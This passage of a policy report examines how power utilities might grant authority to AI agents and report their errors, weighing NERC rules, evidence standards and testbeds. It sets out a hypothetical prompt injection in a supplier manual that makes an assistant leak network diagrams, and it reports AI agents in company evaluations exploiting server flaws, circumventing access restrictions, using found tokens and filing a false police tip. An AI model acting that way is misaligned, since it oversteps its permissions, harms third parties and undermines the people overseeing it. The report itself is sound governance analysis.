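Operators should also be free to refuse updates to the assistant itself. NERC's TOP-001 requires companies to give operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and control equipment. Updating an alarm assistant arguably counts as such maintenance. If so, the operators on shift could refuse an update while a storm was approaching.

### Relays act without approval

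Protective relays and automatic generation control already operate without human approval of each action. They act too quickly for anyone to give it, and waiting would make the grid far more dangerous. Anyone who insists on human approval for AI agents has to explain why these systems can do without it. If software can disconnect a city's supply line on its own, it seems arbitrary to require approval before an AI agent changes a voltage setting.

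The usual reply is that relays are predictable. Language models are less predictable, mainly because a utility cannot know what a model will do with an input nobody has tried. Randomness is only a small part of the problem. A column in the trade publication RTO Insider warns that careless use of AI could import "stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism", but a developer can remove most of the randomness from a language model, so that the same input nearly always gives the same output.

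A relay's behavior is narrow, and engineers specify it in advance. A simple overcurrent relay measures current and trips a particular breaker when the current stays above a set value for a set time. An engineer can calculate the settings, a colleague can review them, and a technician can inject test currents to confirm that the relay trips when it should. By the time the relay goes into service, people have in effect approved every action it can take. They can't do that for an agent that chooses among dozens of tools based on free text.

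Relays also operate wrongly. According to NERC's statistics, several percent of protection system operations are misoperations, many of them caused by wrong settings. Utilities must investigate these and correct the causes, which they can do because an engineer can usually trace a wrong trip to a setting, a wire or a failed part. An agent's wrong choice is harder to trace, and correcting one instruction may change how the agent behaves in other situations.

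The objection is still partly right, because approving each action is not the only way to control software. If a utility narrows an agent's task until engineers can specify and test its behavior as they do a relay's, the case for requiring approval of every action weakens.

### New York's inquiry into AI use

Regulators have started to ask how much utilities rely on AI. The New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on September 17, 2026, though the headline of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, could suggest that the state has already examined the utilities and found them dependent. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which carries the same story, reports that electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies and procedures. The commission will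 then judge those procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year.

So the commission raised its concern about "growing dependency" before it had collected the inventories. Its list of risks includes hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, so an old demand-forecasting model counts as well as an LLM. Most uses known so far have little to do with operating breakers. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service, and Utility Dive describes drone images that help the New York Power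 Authority manage vegetation.

For each entry in the inventory, the commission could ask which of the four arrangements applies, how many recommendations each reviewer handles per shift, how many they reject, and when staff last did the job with the AI switched off. The answers would reveal much more about dependency than a statement that a human is in the loop. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking, and the utility could find out which by planting errors in a simulator.

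## What counts as a reportable incident

Inventories like New York's show regulators where utilities use AI, but regulators and other utilities depend on incident reports to learn what has gone wrong. Most reporting rules cover attacks or blackouts, but an AI assistant can cause problems that are neither.

### NERC's two definitions

CIP-008, the NERC standard on incident reporting and response for high- and medium-impact systems, relies on two glossary terms. Their current wording comes from NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval*, filed in March 2019. FERC approved the wording that June.

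A Cyber Security Incident is "a malicious act or suspicious event" that does at least one of the following:

- compromises, or attempts to compromise, the electronic perimeter, the physical perimeter, or the access control or monitoring systems of a high- or medium-impact BES Cyber System
- disrupts, or attempts to disrupt, the operation of any BES Cyber System

A Reportable Cyber Security Incident is one that compromised or disrupted a BES Cyber System that performs a reliability task. An incident also counts if it compromised or disrupted the electronic perimeter, or the electronic access control or monitoring systems, of a high- or medium-impact BES Cyber System.

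The utility must give notice within one hour of determining that an incident is reportable. For an attempt to compromise a system, it has until the end of the next calendar day. Notices go to the E-ISAC, an information-sharing center that NERC runs for the industry, and in the United States also to CISA. They must give the functional impact, the attack vector and the level of intrusion, as far as the utility knows them. Each utility sets its own criteria for what counts as an attempt, so it doesn't have to report every routine scan of its firewall. Under CIP-003, owners of low-impact sites must also notify the E-ISAC of reportable incidents, but the one-hour deadline doesn't apply to them.

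The duty to report attempts is fairly new. FERC ordered it in *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018) because the older rule covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a reliability task. Under that rule, utilities reported no incidents for 2015 and 2016, although other federal agencies knew of dozens in the energy sector. The zero count reflected the narrow definition more than the risk, and AI errors could now go unreported for the same reason. The next version, NERC's *CIP-008-7* (2024), becomes mandatory in 2028 as part of the virtualization package and doesn't extend the duty to accidents.

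### Six reporting rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | A malicious act or suspicious event that compromises or disrupts a control system or its defenses, or attempts to | One hour; end of the next calendar day for an attempt | E-ISAC and CISA |
| EOP-004, NERC's event reporting standard | Listed grid events, such as cutting off 100 MW or more of customers in an emergency, or losing all monitoring or control at a control center for 30 minutes | 24 hours, or the end of the next business day if later | NERC, and others named in the utility's plan |
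| OE-417, a US Energy Department form | Reportable incidents and attempts under CIP-008; other cyber events that interrupt or could affect the grid; cutting off 100 MW or more under emergency policy | One hour, six hours or longer, depending on the event | Department of Energy |
| CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (as proposed, not yet in force) | A "substantial" cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA |
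| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | The national response team or regulator |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for disrupted infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |

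Article 73 requires the provider of the AI system to report incidents, while the other rules place that duty on the company that runs the infrastructure. Article 73 will matter to utilities only once the Act's high-risk rules apply, in December 2027.

CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its duties won't apply until CISA finalizes a rule. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed the October 2025 deadline. The agency sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, where it was still pending on November 10. According to Mascellino, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA for now. However, CIP-008 separately requires power companies to notify it. A US waterworks has no comparable duty under any rule in the table until CIRCIA takes effect.

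### Three events

In the first case, a utility asks an agent to reduce nuisance alarms. The agent raises a transformer's alarm limit from 95°C to 115°C. The weather stays cool, the transformer never gets hot, and a technician finds the new limit nine days later.

In another case, a supplier's manual contains a hidden instruction. A vendor-hosted office assistant reads the manual, collects 30 network diagrams from the utility's document store and emails them to an outside address.

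Suppose an assistant mistakes a line's normal rating for its higher emergency rating and tells an operator that the line will trip within minutes unless demand falls. The operator cuts off 120 MW of customers for 20 minutes, although the line was never in danger.

| Rule | Changed alarm limit | Leaked diagrams | Dropped load |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | No | Probably not | No |
| EOP-004 | No | No | Probably |
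| OE-417 | Probably not | Arguable | Yes, within an hour |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| NIS2 | Arguable; voluntary if it counts as a near miss | Probably | Arguable |
| Article 73 | No | No | Only if someone comes to serious harm and the product is high-risk |

### Definitions that require malice

The changed alarm limit might count as a "suspicious event" at first, since an intruder could make the same change to silence an alarm. The suspicion ends when the log shows that the utility's own agent made the change. Nobody acted maliciously, so CIP-008 requires no notice. A notice would also be hard to write, because there was no attack vector or intrusion to describe.

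OE-417 looks broader because it covers cyber events that could affect reliability, but its instructions tie a cyber event to unauthorized access, and the agent had permission to edit alarm limits. CISA's 2024 proposal under CIRCIA raises the same difficulty. It counts serious effects "regardless of cause", but only if the event is a cyber incident, meaning it jeopardized a system or its information "without lawful authority". It isn't clear whether an agent lacks authority when it does something nobody wanted using permissions the utility gave it.

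CISA's current reporting form also focuses on attacks. According to Mascellino, it lists malicious software, social engineering, hacking and insider threats as the four kinds of incident. A hidden instruction in a manual could be reported as social engineering, but an agent's own mistake doesn't fit any of the four categories.

NIS2 comes closest to covering the alarm limit, because its definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the integrity of data, with or without an attacker. An incident is significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, even if none occurs. A utility could reasonably argue that a single muted alarm doesn't meet that test.

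### Definitions that require an intrusion

CIP-008 probably doesn't apply to the leak of the diagrams, even though it was plainly malicious. The documents were on the office network, outside the electronic perimeter, and nobody compromised or disrupted a BES Cyber System. CIP-008 might apply if the assistant ran inside the perimeter and sent the files out from there.

CIP-011 requires the utility to protect such diagrams, so the leak may reveal a violation. The utility would normally report that to its regional auditor as a compliance matter, with no one-hour deadline. The auditor judges the utility's conduct, while the E-ISAC warns other companies, some of which may have received the same manual.

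A cautious utility would file an OE-417 within six hours, but on a narrow reading of the form, a US power company could tell only its auditor about the leak. The proposed CIRCIA rule would probably close this gap, because it covers a substantial loss of confidentiality. It also covers unauthorized access to private information through a compromised hosting provider or supply chain. This second category fits prompt injection poorly, because nobody broke into the vendor's systems and the assistant used an email tool that the utility had approved.

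### Definitions that require a physical effect

Rules based on physical effects cover the dropped load best. OE-417 requires a report within an hour if the utility cuts off 100 MW or more under its emergency policy, whatever the reason. EOP-004 has the same threshold but refers to load shedding "resulting from a BES Emergency". A utility could argue that, strictly, a false belief in an emergency doesn't qualify, but it would be unwise to rely on that. If the operator had cut off 80 MW, neither threshold would have been met.

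The report may still not mention AI. OE-417's list of causes includes operator action, and the utility could truthfully tick that box. It can describe the assistant in the written account, but the form has no box for it. A researcher who later searched the forms for events involving AI would find only those where the utility chose to mention it. The Energy Department could easily fix this by adding a box for software that recommended or took the action.

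Article 73 covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so advice to an operator could count. But a 20-minute outage is hard to call irreversible, and the European Commission's examples suggest that a tool that only advises operators may not be high-risk. If the utility had become the provider, for instance by adapting a general-purpose product, it could have even less to report under Article 73, because providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

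### The false police tip

An error can also go unreported because nobody notices it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

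Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form for tips about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police site. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives October 7 as the day Anthropic told the police, but Anthropic's own note gives October 8.

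Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about the tip. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to find the submission and about nine more to tell the police. None of the deadlines in the table would have shortened the 72 days, because they all start only when a company determines, recognizes or learns that something has happened.

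The instructions also had a gap. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. Similarly, a utility might forbid an agent to open breakers but forget to forbid changing alarm limits. Monitoring that checked only for broken instructions would then miss a change to those limits.

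The AI agent in an incident may also belong to someone outside the utility. In another case from Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. Because requests with valid tokens can look normal to a server's owner, a utility whose public outage map was used this way might first hear of it from the AI company.

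Even a company with complete records can miss such events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cyber tests. The search found three cases but left out a set of transcripts it should have covered. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity.

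All these events happened in tests and internal work at an AI company, so they don't show how often an agent in a control room would misbehave. A utility has an advantage over Anthropic because it can keep a list of approved changes. Software that compared this list with the actual settings every night would have found the new alarm limit within a day.

### Records an investigation needs

To find out why the agent raised the alarm limit, an investigator needs records that several companies may hold.

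| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether anyone asked for the action or forbade it | The utility has the user's request; the product's vendor often has the standing instructions |
| Data the model read | Whether a bad measurement, an old procedure or a hidden instruction misled it | The utility has the sources, but not always the exact passages the model received |
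| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, in what order, and what came back | The product's vendor, and the systems on which the tools acted |
| Model version and settings | Which model an investigator should test | The AI company, and sometimes the vendor |
| Approvals | Who accepted the action, what the screen showed and how long they looked | The utility |

The passages the model retrieves are the easiest part of the record to lose. If the utility logs only that the model opened a procedure, and someone later revises that procedure, nobody can reconstruct the text the model retrieved. The software should therefore save that text with each answer, or save a reference to a version the utility can't overwrite.

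Existing record-keeping rules are of limited help. CIP-007 requires utilities to keep certain security logs for at least 90 days at high-impact systems and medium-impact control centers, but those logs cover logins and malicious code, not prompts or tool calls. Ninety days is also short if the warning comes from outside the utility. The Philadelphia police heard about an error 81 days after it happened. With the same delay, a utility that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have nine days left to secure them.

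Some AI companies delete business customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days or less, and some will agree not to store them at all. Utilities have good reason to want this, because the inputs may contain network diagrams, but the AI company then can't supply the evidence later. It makes sense for the utility to keep the full record on its own systems and for the AI company to keep as little as possible. The vendor's product then has to export everything in the table, including standing instructions that the vendor may regard as a trade secret.

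European law goes somewhat further, requiring providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An AI company that hosts the model could easily cause a violation by replacing it on schedule without knowing that an incident has occurred. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would require companies to keep records for two years after a report, but the records it lists are mostly traces of attackers.

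### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

An agent's error may not recur when an investigator gives it the same request, unlike a relay's wrong trip, which a technician can reproduce by injecting the same current.

An error may not recur in reruns, partly because of chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%). If every run had the same 21% chance, ten reruns would all be clean about one time in ten. If an error occurs once in 1,000 runs, 1,000 reruns would all be clean 37% of the time.

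The conditions also change. A week later, the alarm list is different, someone has corrected the procedure, and the AI company may have updated or withdrawn the model. Small differences matter more for an agent than for an assistant that gives one answer, because each of its steps depends on the results of earlier ones. An agent that opens a different file first may never reach the point where it went wrong. A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't at fault.

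Full records allow a better test, in which the investigator restores the text the model had just before the bad step, runs only that step many times, and then changes one element to see what difference it makes. Anthropic did something like this after the earlier incidents. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, which suggests that mistaking the situation for a simulation wasn't the whole explanation. In the alarm case, the investigator could delete the sentence that described the summer alarms as a nuisance and see whether the agent still raised the limit. The utility would need access to the same model version, which it should secure in the contract.

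### A duty to report near misses

The changed alarm limit was a near miss. NIS2 defines near misses and lets companies report them voluntarily. NERC has a voluntary program for analyzing grid events and publishes anonymous lessons from it. CIP-008 requires companies to report one kind of near miss, failed attacks, but none of the six rules clearly requires a report when an AI system nearly causes harm by mistake.

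The best argument for requiring reports of near misses is that many utilities may depend on the same model. Suppose 60 control centers use one product and each has a serious near miss every two years. No single center would see enough cases to find a pattern, but together they would have 30 a year. If 12 of those happened after the same model update, the vendor could withdraw the update before an error did any damage.

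The amount of reporting work depends on which errors must be reported. An assistant that makes three wrong recommendations in each 12-hour shift makes 2,190 a year. If an operator caught 90% of them and had to report each one, it would file 1,971 reports. At half an hour each, the reports would take nearly 1,000 hours, about half of one employee's working year, and people would learn nothing from most of them.

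Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) notes that one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). A separate AI form with yet another deadline would work against that effort.

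A narrower duty would be worth the effort. A utility would report an AI error only if it got past the check meant to stop it and either changed an operational system or could have endangered people or the grid. The alarm limit error would qualify, but a bad draft that an operator rejected would not. The utility could instead report the number of rejected drafts each quarter. It should also report how many recommendations the assistant made, because otherwise a utility that checks carefully and finds more errors would look worse than one that doesn't check.

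This reporting duty would fit better in EOP-004 than in CIP-008. EOP-004 already covers events without attackers, and its reports go to NERC staff who study equipment failures and operator errors. NERC could add one event type to the standard's list and keep the 24-hour deadline, which is soon enough for an event that has done no damage.

Fear of penalties could keep people from reporting incidents. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation near misses, running since 1976, is a partial model. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A utility whose agent exceeded its permissions may have broken a CIP requirement, and it will be more willing to report the incident if NERC promises not to base an enforcement case on the report. The promise shouldn't cover a utility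 that had ignored the same error before.

Incident reports could help attackers, because an exact account of how the hidden instruction obtained the diagrams would show them how to do the same to every other customer of that assistant. Anthropic declined to name the organizations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Existing legal protections for sensitive reports may not fit AI errors. Mascellino notes that a CISA program can shield voluntary reports from disclosure. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that infrastructure associations want Congress to pass a ten-year renewal of the law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats. An accident with no attacker may not count as a threat under that law.

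A report can be useful without the dangerous details. It could name the product, the model version and the kind of tool involved, describe the effect, and identify which safeguard caught the error or failed to. The utility would leave out the transcript and the names of its substations. The vendor needs the exact text of the transcript to fix the fault, and should get it directly from the utility under a confidentiality agreement. Other customers could get an immediate warning to switch off the affected tool, and the technical explanation once the vendor has a fix.

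## How much authority to allow, and on what evidence

Utilities need to know how often AI systems go wrong in real operations before they give an agent more authority. They could learn this from good incident reports, but few exist so far. The experts who advise utilities also disagree about how much an agent should be allowed to do.

### A scale of authority

A utility can place an AI system on a six-step scale according to what its logins and tools allow.

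| Authority | Grid example | How an error could reach equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Read public material | Answers questions from weather forecasts and published standards | Someone believes a wrong answer and acts on it |
| Read plant data | Summarizes live alarms | An operator acts, or fails to act, because of a bad summary |
| Draft | Writes a switching order | An operator carries out the bad order |
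| Act after approval | Opens a breaker once a named operator accepts | The operator accepts a bad proposal |
| Act within fixed limits | Changes a voltage setting by up to 2% without asking | The bad action falls inside the limits |
| Act freely | Decides and carries out all the switching in a district | Directly, unless local protection blocks it |

An instruction in a prompt doesn't lower a system's place on the scale. If a utility tells an agent to write only drafts but gives it a login that can open breakers, the agent has the authority to act freely. One product can also have different authority for different jobs. CAISO's Genie, for instance, reads grid data and drafts reports, but has no known connection to grid controls.

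The biggest change comes between drafting actions and carrying them out after approval, because the agent then needs write access to the control system. If the approval screen fails, or someone switches it off during a busy night, the agent already has the access to act without approval.

### Where the main positions fall

Alrich takes the strictest position. In his February 2026 article for Energy Central, he argues that utilities should never let an AI agent control the systems they use to run or monitor the bulk grid. He doesn't object to a model advising an authorized person, who then decides what to do.

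*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) says that in the most critical systems, which it equates with high-impact BES Cyber Systems, generative AI may guide the operator, but a person must act as "command broker" and decide on every action. The briefing comes from a group of control-system suppliers, including ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, that supported research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the briefing, which notes that it is not an official ISA position.

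The briefing's table places this "bright line" between high and medium impact. But it also requires a command broker at medium impact and allows generative AI "limited autonomous actions" only at low impact, so the relevant line for a language model is between medium and low. Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact and would therefore allow these actions, including each of 40 small solar plants that a single contractor's agent might be able to log in to.

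*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, ranks uses of AI by how much harm could follow if an attacker exploited them. Predictive maintenance ranks lowest, fault location is moderate to high, and autonomous grid control is highest. The paper would vary AI's authority by use, letting it send customers outage messages by itself but keeping a transmission breaker under human supervision. The ranking is based on ten kinds of attack, such as poisoned training data, so it is less informative about mistakes a model makes without being attacked.

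The December 2025 guide from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises against using LLMs for safety decisions and recommends limiting AI's active control when no person is in the loop. The May 2026 guide from ASD's ACSC tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but also recommends "graduated autonomy", which means giving an agent more independence in stages and reducing it after failures.

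These two recommendations are compatible if agents gain autonomy only within low-risk work, and the guide advises designers to keep agents from moving into riskier activities on their own. But it also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which implies that agents will sometimes take them, so a utility could cite the guide to support either a cautious policy or a fairly ambitious one.

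US energy policy promotes AI adoption. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) cites two presidential initiatives that encourage the use of AI in the energy grid and $293 million for 26 science and technology challenges. It also promotes security testing but sets no limit on what AI may control.

| Source | Most authority for an LLM in grid control | Main condition |
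|---|---|---|
| Alrich, in Energy Central | Draft | An authorized person decides and acts |
| *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* | Act after approval; limited action alone at low-impact sites | A human command broker at high and medium impact |
| Stewart and colleagues | Act within fixed limits, for specific functions | A successful pilot and a manual fallback |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Act after approval, in most cases | No safety decisions |
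| ASD's ACSC | Depends on the task | Low-risk tasks first, with more autonomy in stages |
| Department of Energy | No limit given | Testing encouraged |

### Alrich's argument, premise by premise

Alrich's case against AI control runs as follows:

1. A utility should accept a technology's risks only if it can assess them before deployment, and if the supplier will fix serious problems or at least warn users about them.
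2. Nobody can audit a large language model, because its workings are too complex for a person to follow.
3. Nobody can definitively fix one, because a problem that the supplier blocks may come back in a slightly different form.
4. An AI agent should therefore never control a system that operates or monitors the grid.

The first premise is reasonable, but Alrich applies it very strictly when he writes that the grid "needs 100% certainty". Nothing on the grid meets that standard. Relays trip when they shouldn't, operators make mistakes, and the N-1 rule exists because equipment fails. A utility can reasonably demand good evidence that the risk is small, but not evidence that it is zero.

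Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem. According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, US nuclear plants had replaced some safety-related circuit boards with small computers by the early 2010s. Some engineers consider 20,000 lines of code the limit for formal methods (mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified), and the software on these computers was well over that. In their license applications, plants discussed performance testing as a substitute for formal methods, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the upgrades. For some extremely critical systems, engineers also surrounded complex equipment with a simple logic device that they could test completely.

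The second premise is true if an audit means reading the model and understanding why it gives each answer. Researchers are working on tools that explain models' decisions, but CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether these tools would be adequate for OT. But an audit can also mean checking what a system does, which a utility can do with a language model.

Utilities can't read an operator's brain, so they judge operators by their conduct in exams, simulators and supervised shifts. It seems unfair to rule out an AI agent because it can only be judged the same way. This is a good reply to Alrich, but it has limits. An exam works for people because someone who answers 100 switching questions well almost certainly also knows not to energize a line while a crew is working on it. A model may answer all 100 and then make an error that no trained operator would. Also, 60 control centers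 that use the same model could all get the same wrong answer on the same day, whereas operators tend to make mistakes one at a time.

A utility can test a model on the same emergency 1,000 times, which a human operator would not tolerate. The utility can therefore legitimately judge the model by its behavior, but it needs far more tests than it would for a person.

The third premise is partly right. A supplier that retrains a model can't promise that an error is gone for good. Ordinary software isn't always easy to fix either. The first patch for Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging library that Alrich cites as an example of a fixable flaw, was incomplete. More importantly, a utility can fix some problems without changing the model. If an agent wrongly raises a transformer's alarm limit, the utility can remove its permission to change alarm limits, and that error can't recur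 however anyone words the request. Removing permissions doesn't help when the agent chooses badly among actions it still needs to take, such as opening the wrong breaker.

Alrich's argument is therefore strong against letting an agent act freely but much weaker against letting it act within fixed limits. He also allows AI advice too readily, assuming that few people in the industry would follow it blindly. Trained professionals often accept wrong computer advice, and a switching order drafted by an AI can affect the grid within minutes.

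The suppliers draw their line based on determinism, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. They would let conventional machine learning act alone even in the most critical systems, because engineers can test it more fully, but they rule out generative AI there because its answers vary. However, a deterministic system can still be wrong. In one of the briefing's own fictional cases, a conventional machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power a car-charging station can safely draw. An AI assistant passes on the advice, a human operator accepts it, and the overloaded feeder disconnects, causing an outage.

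### What refusal costs

Keeping AI out of operations also has drawbacks. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of going without AI as high for fault detection, moderate for outage management and autonomous grid control, and low for predictive maintenance. They argue that without AI, crews may take longer to find a fallen line, and people working by hand may not keep up in a widespread emergency.

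Together, the laboratory's two rankings support using AI to read and advise. Refusing AI does the most harm in fault detection, where software can help without operating anything. Autonomous control is the riskiest use, and going without it does only moderate harm. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They also cover all kinds of AI, but a utility could refuse language-model agents and still use older machine learning to detect faults.

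The most immediate drawback of turning down an assistant's help is the added workload. A utility that does so for work such as CAISO's outage reviews has to hire more people or accept slower reviews. Retirements add to the problem, because an operator with 30 years' experience may know things that no procedure mentions, such as which substation always loses communications in freezing rain. An assistant could help record that knowledge before the operator leaves. But if new operators learn mainly by approving an assistant's drafts, they may never build the same knowledge.

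A ban may also lead engineers to use public chatbots on their own phones, where the utility has no log of that use. It isn't known how often this happens in control rooms.

A utility that refuses AI may still have to coordinate with neighbors whose software reacts in seconds. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that operators with AI assistance and operators without it can make incompatible decisions.

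Utilities still have reason not to rush to give agents control. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that safeguards need to come before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that changing course becomes too expensive. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. A utility that waits a year to let an agent act alone loses a year of savings, but if it grants that authority and then lets its experienced operators go, it may need many years to reverse the decision.

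### The rule of three

Before giving an agent more authority, a utility needs to estimate how often the agent fails. If the agent completes *n* independent trials without failing, the utility can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below about 3/*n* (the rule of three).

The rule follows from a short calculation. If an agent fails in a share *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a utility needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total.

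A utility that handles 500 outage requests a night would reach 30,000 in 60 nights. One that writes 20 switching orders a day would need about four years. Someone also has to check each result, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. If the reviewers notice only half of the errors, finding none in 30,000 results shows only that the error rate is below about two in 10,000.

Even an error rate of one in 10,000 may be too high for some work. An agent that took 300 actions per 12-hour shift would take 219,000 a year, about 22 of them wrong. Stewart and colleagues give "correct 99% of the time" as an example of a pilot result that could justify letting AI act without approval in a specific function. At 300 actions a shift, that would mean about 2,190 wrong actions a year that nobody checked beforehand. This might be acceptable for small, reversible changes to a battery's charging schedule,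 but not for operating breakers.

### Why clean trials can mislead

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Thirty thousand rewordings of 30 basic scenarios reveal little about a 31st, and trials during a mild spring reveal little about an ice storm. If storms account for 1% of the cases, 30,000 trials include only 300 storm cases, and no failures in those 300 shows only that the failure rate in storms is below about 1%. The utility should therefore count trials in rare, dangerous conditions separately and use a simulator to get enough of them, although simulated cases include only the problems their designers thought of.

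An average failure rate also doesn't measure the risk from attacks. An agent can pass all its ordinary trials and still be vulnerable to a prompt injection that works every time an attacker uses it. According to ASD's ACSC, many current tests of agents' security are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

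The result also no longer applies once someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools. The utility may not know about the change, since a vendor can update a hosted model without telling its customers. A four-year trial would outlast several generations of models.

Regression tests on saved cases reduce this problem for summaries and drafts, where the next case doesn't depend on the last answer. They work less well for an agent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. A recording of last year's storm can't show what would have happened if the agent had opened a different breaker, so the utility needs a simulator that responds to the agent's actions.

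### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers already have a way to match the evidence they require to the danger involved. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as the separate sensor and shutoff that stop a pump from overdosing chlorine. The table shows the levels for functions that have to act only occasionally, and the number of failure-free trials the rule of three would require for each.

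| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean trials to show at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 |

A language model that passed 30,000 trials would still not qualify for SIL 4. Engineers calculate the failure rate of hardware from data on its parts, but software fails because of design errors, so the standard also sets out how developers must specify, write and check software. The developer of a language model can't trace each behavior back to a written requirement. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards used in OT.

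Most industrial plants run on ordinary controllers that have no safety integrity level. Under the IEC 61511 standard, engineers may assume that such a controller reduces a risk by at most a factor of ten, and they add separate safety functions to provide the rest of the required reduction. Utilities could treat an AI agent the same way.

Suppose a utility wants a harmful action to get through less than once in 100,000 cases. An agent acting alone would need about 300,000 clean trials to show that it meets this target. If an independent SIL 2 safeguard stops at least 99 of every 100 such actions, the agent has to fail less than once in 1,000 cases, which takes about 3,000 clean trials to show. This is a strong reason to keep the agent within fixed limits rather than let it act freely. But the calculation holds only for errors the safeguard can detect, and an interlock can't detect that a healthy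 line is being opened at the wrong moment.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

The US Department of Energy has started building testbeds for AI in the energy sector. Its cybersecurity office, CESER, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched one called Mjölnir in April 2026. Users upload a model, run attacks against it and measure how easily an attacker could change its behavior or extract private data. They can also compare models on the same tests. Mjölnir suits a forecasting model or an open-weight language model better than a hosted one, because a utility that rents a hosted model has no copy to upload.

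Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced it in July. The department explains that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, whereas performance also depends on the instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker offers two kinds of test:

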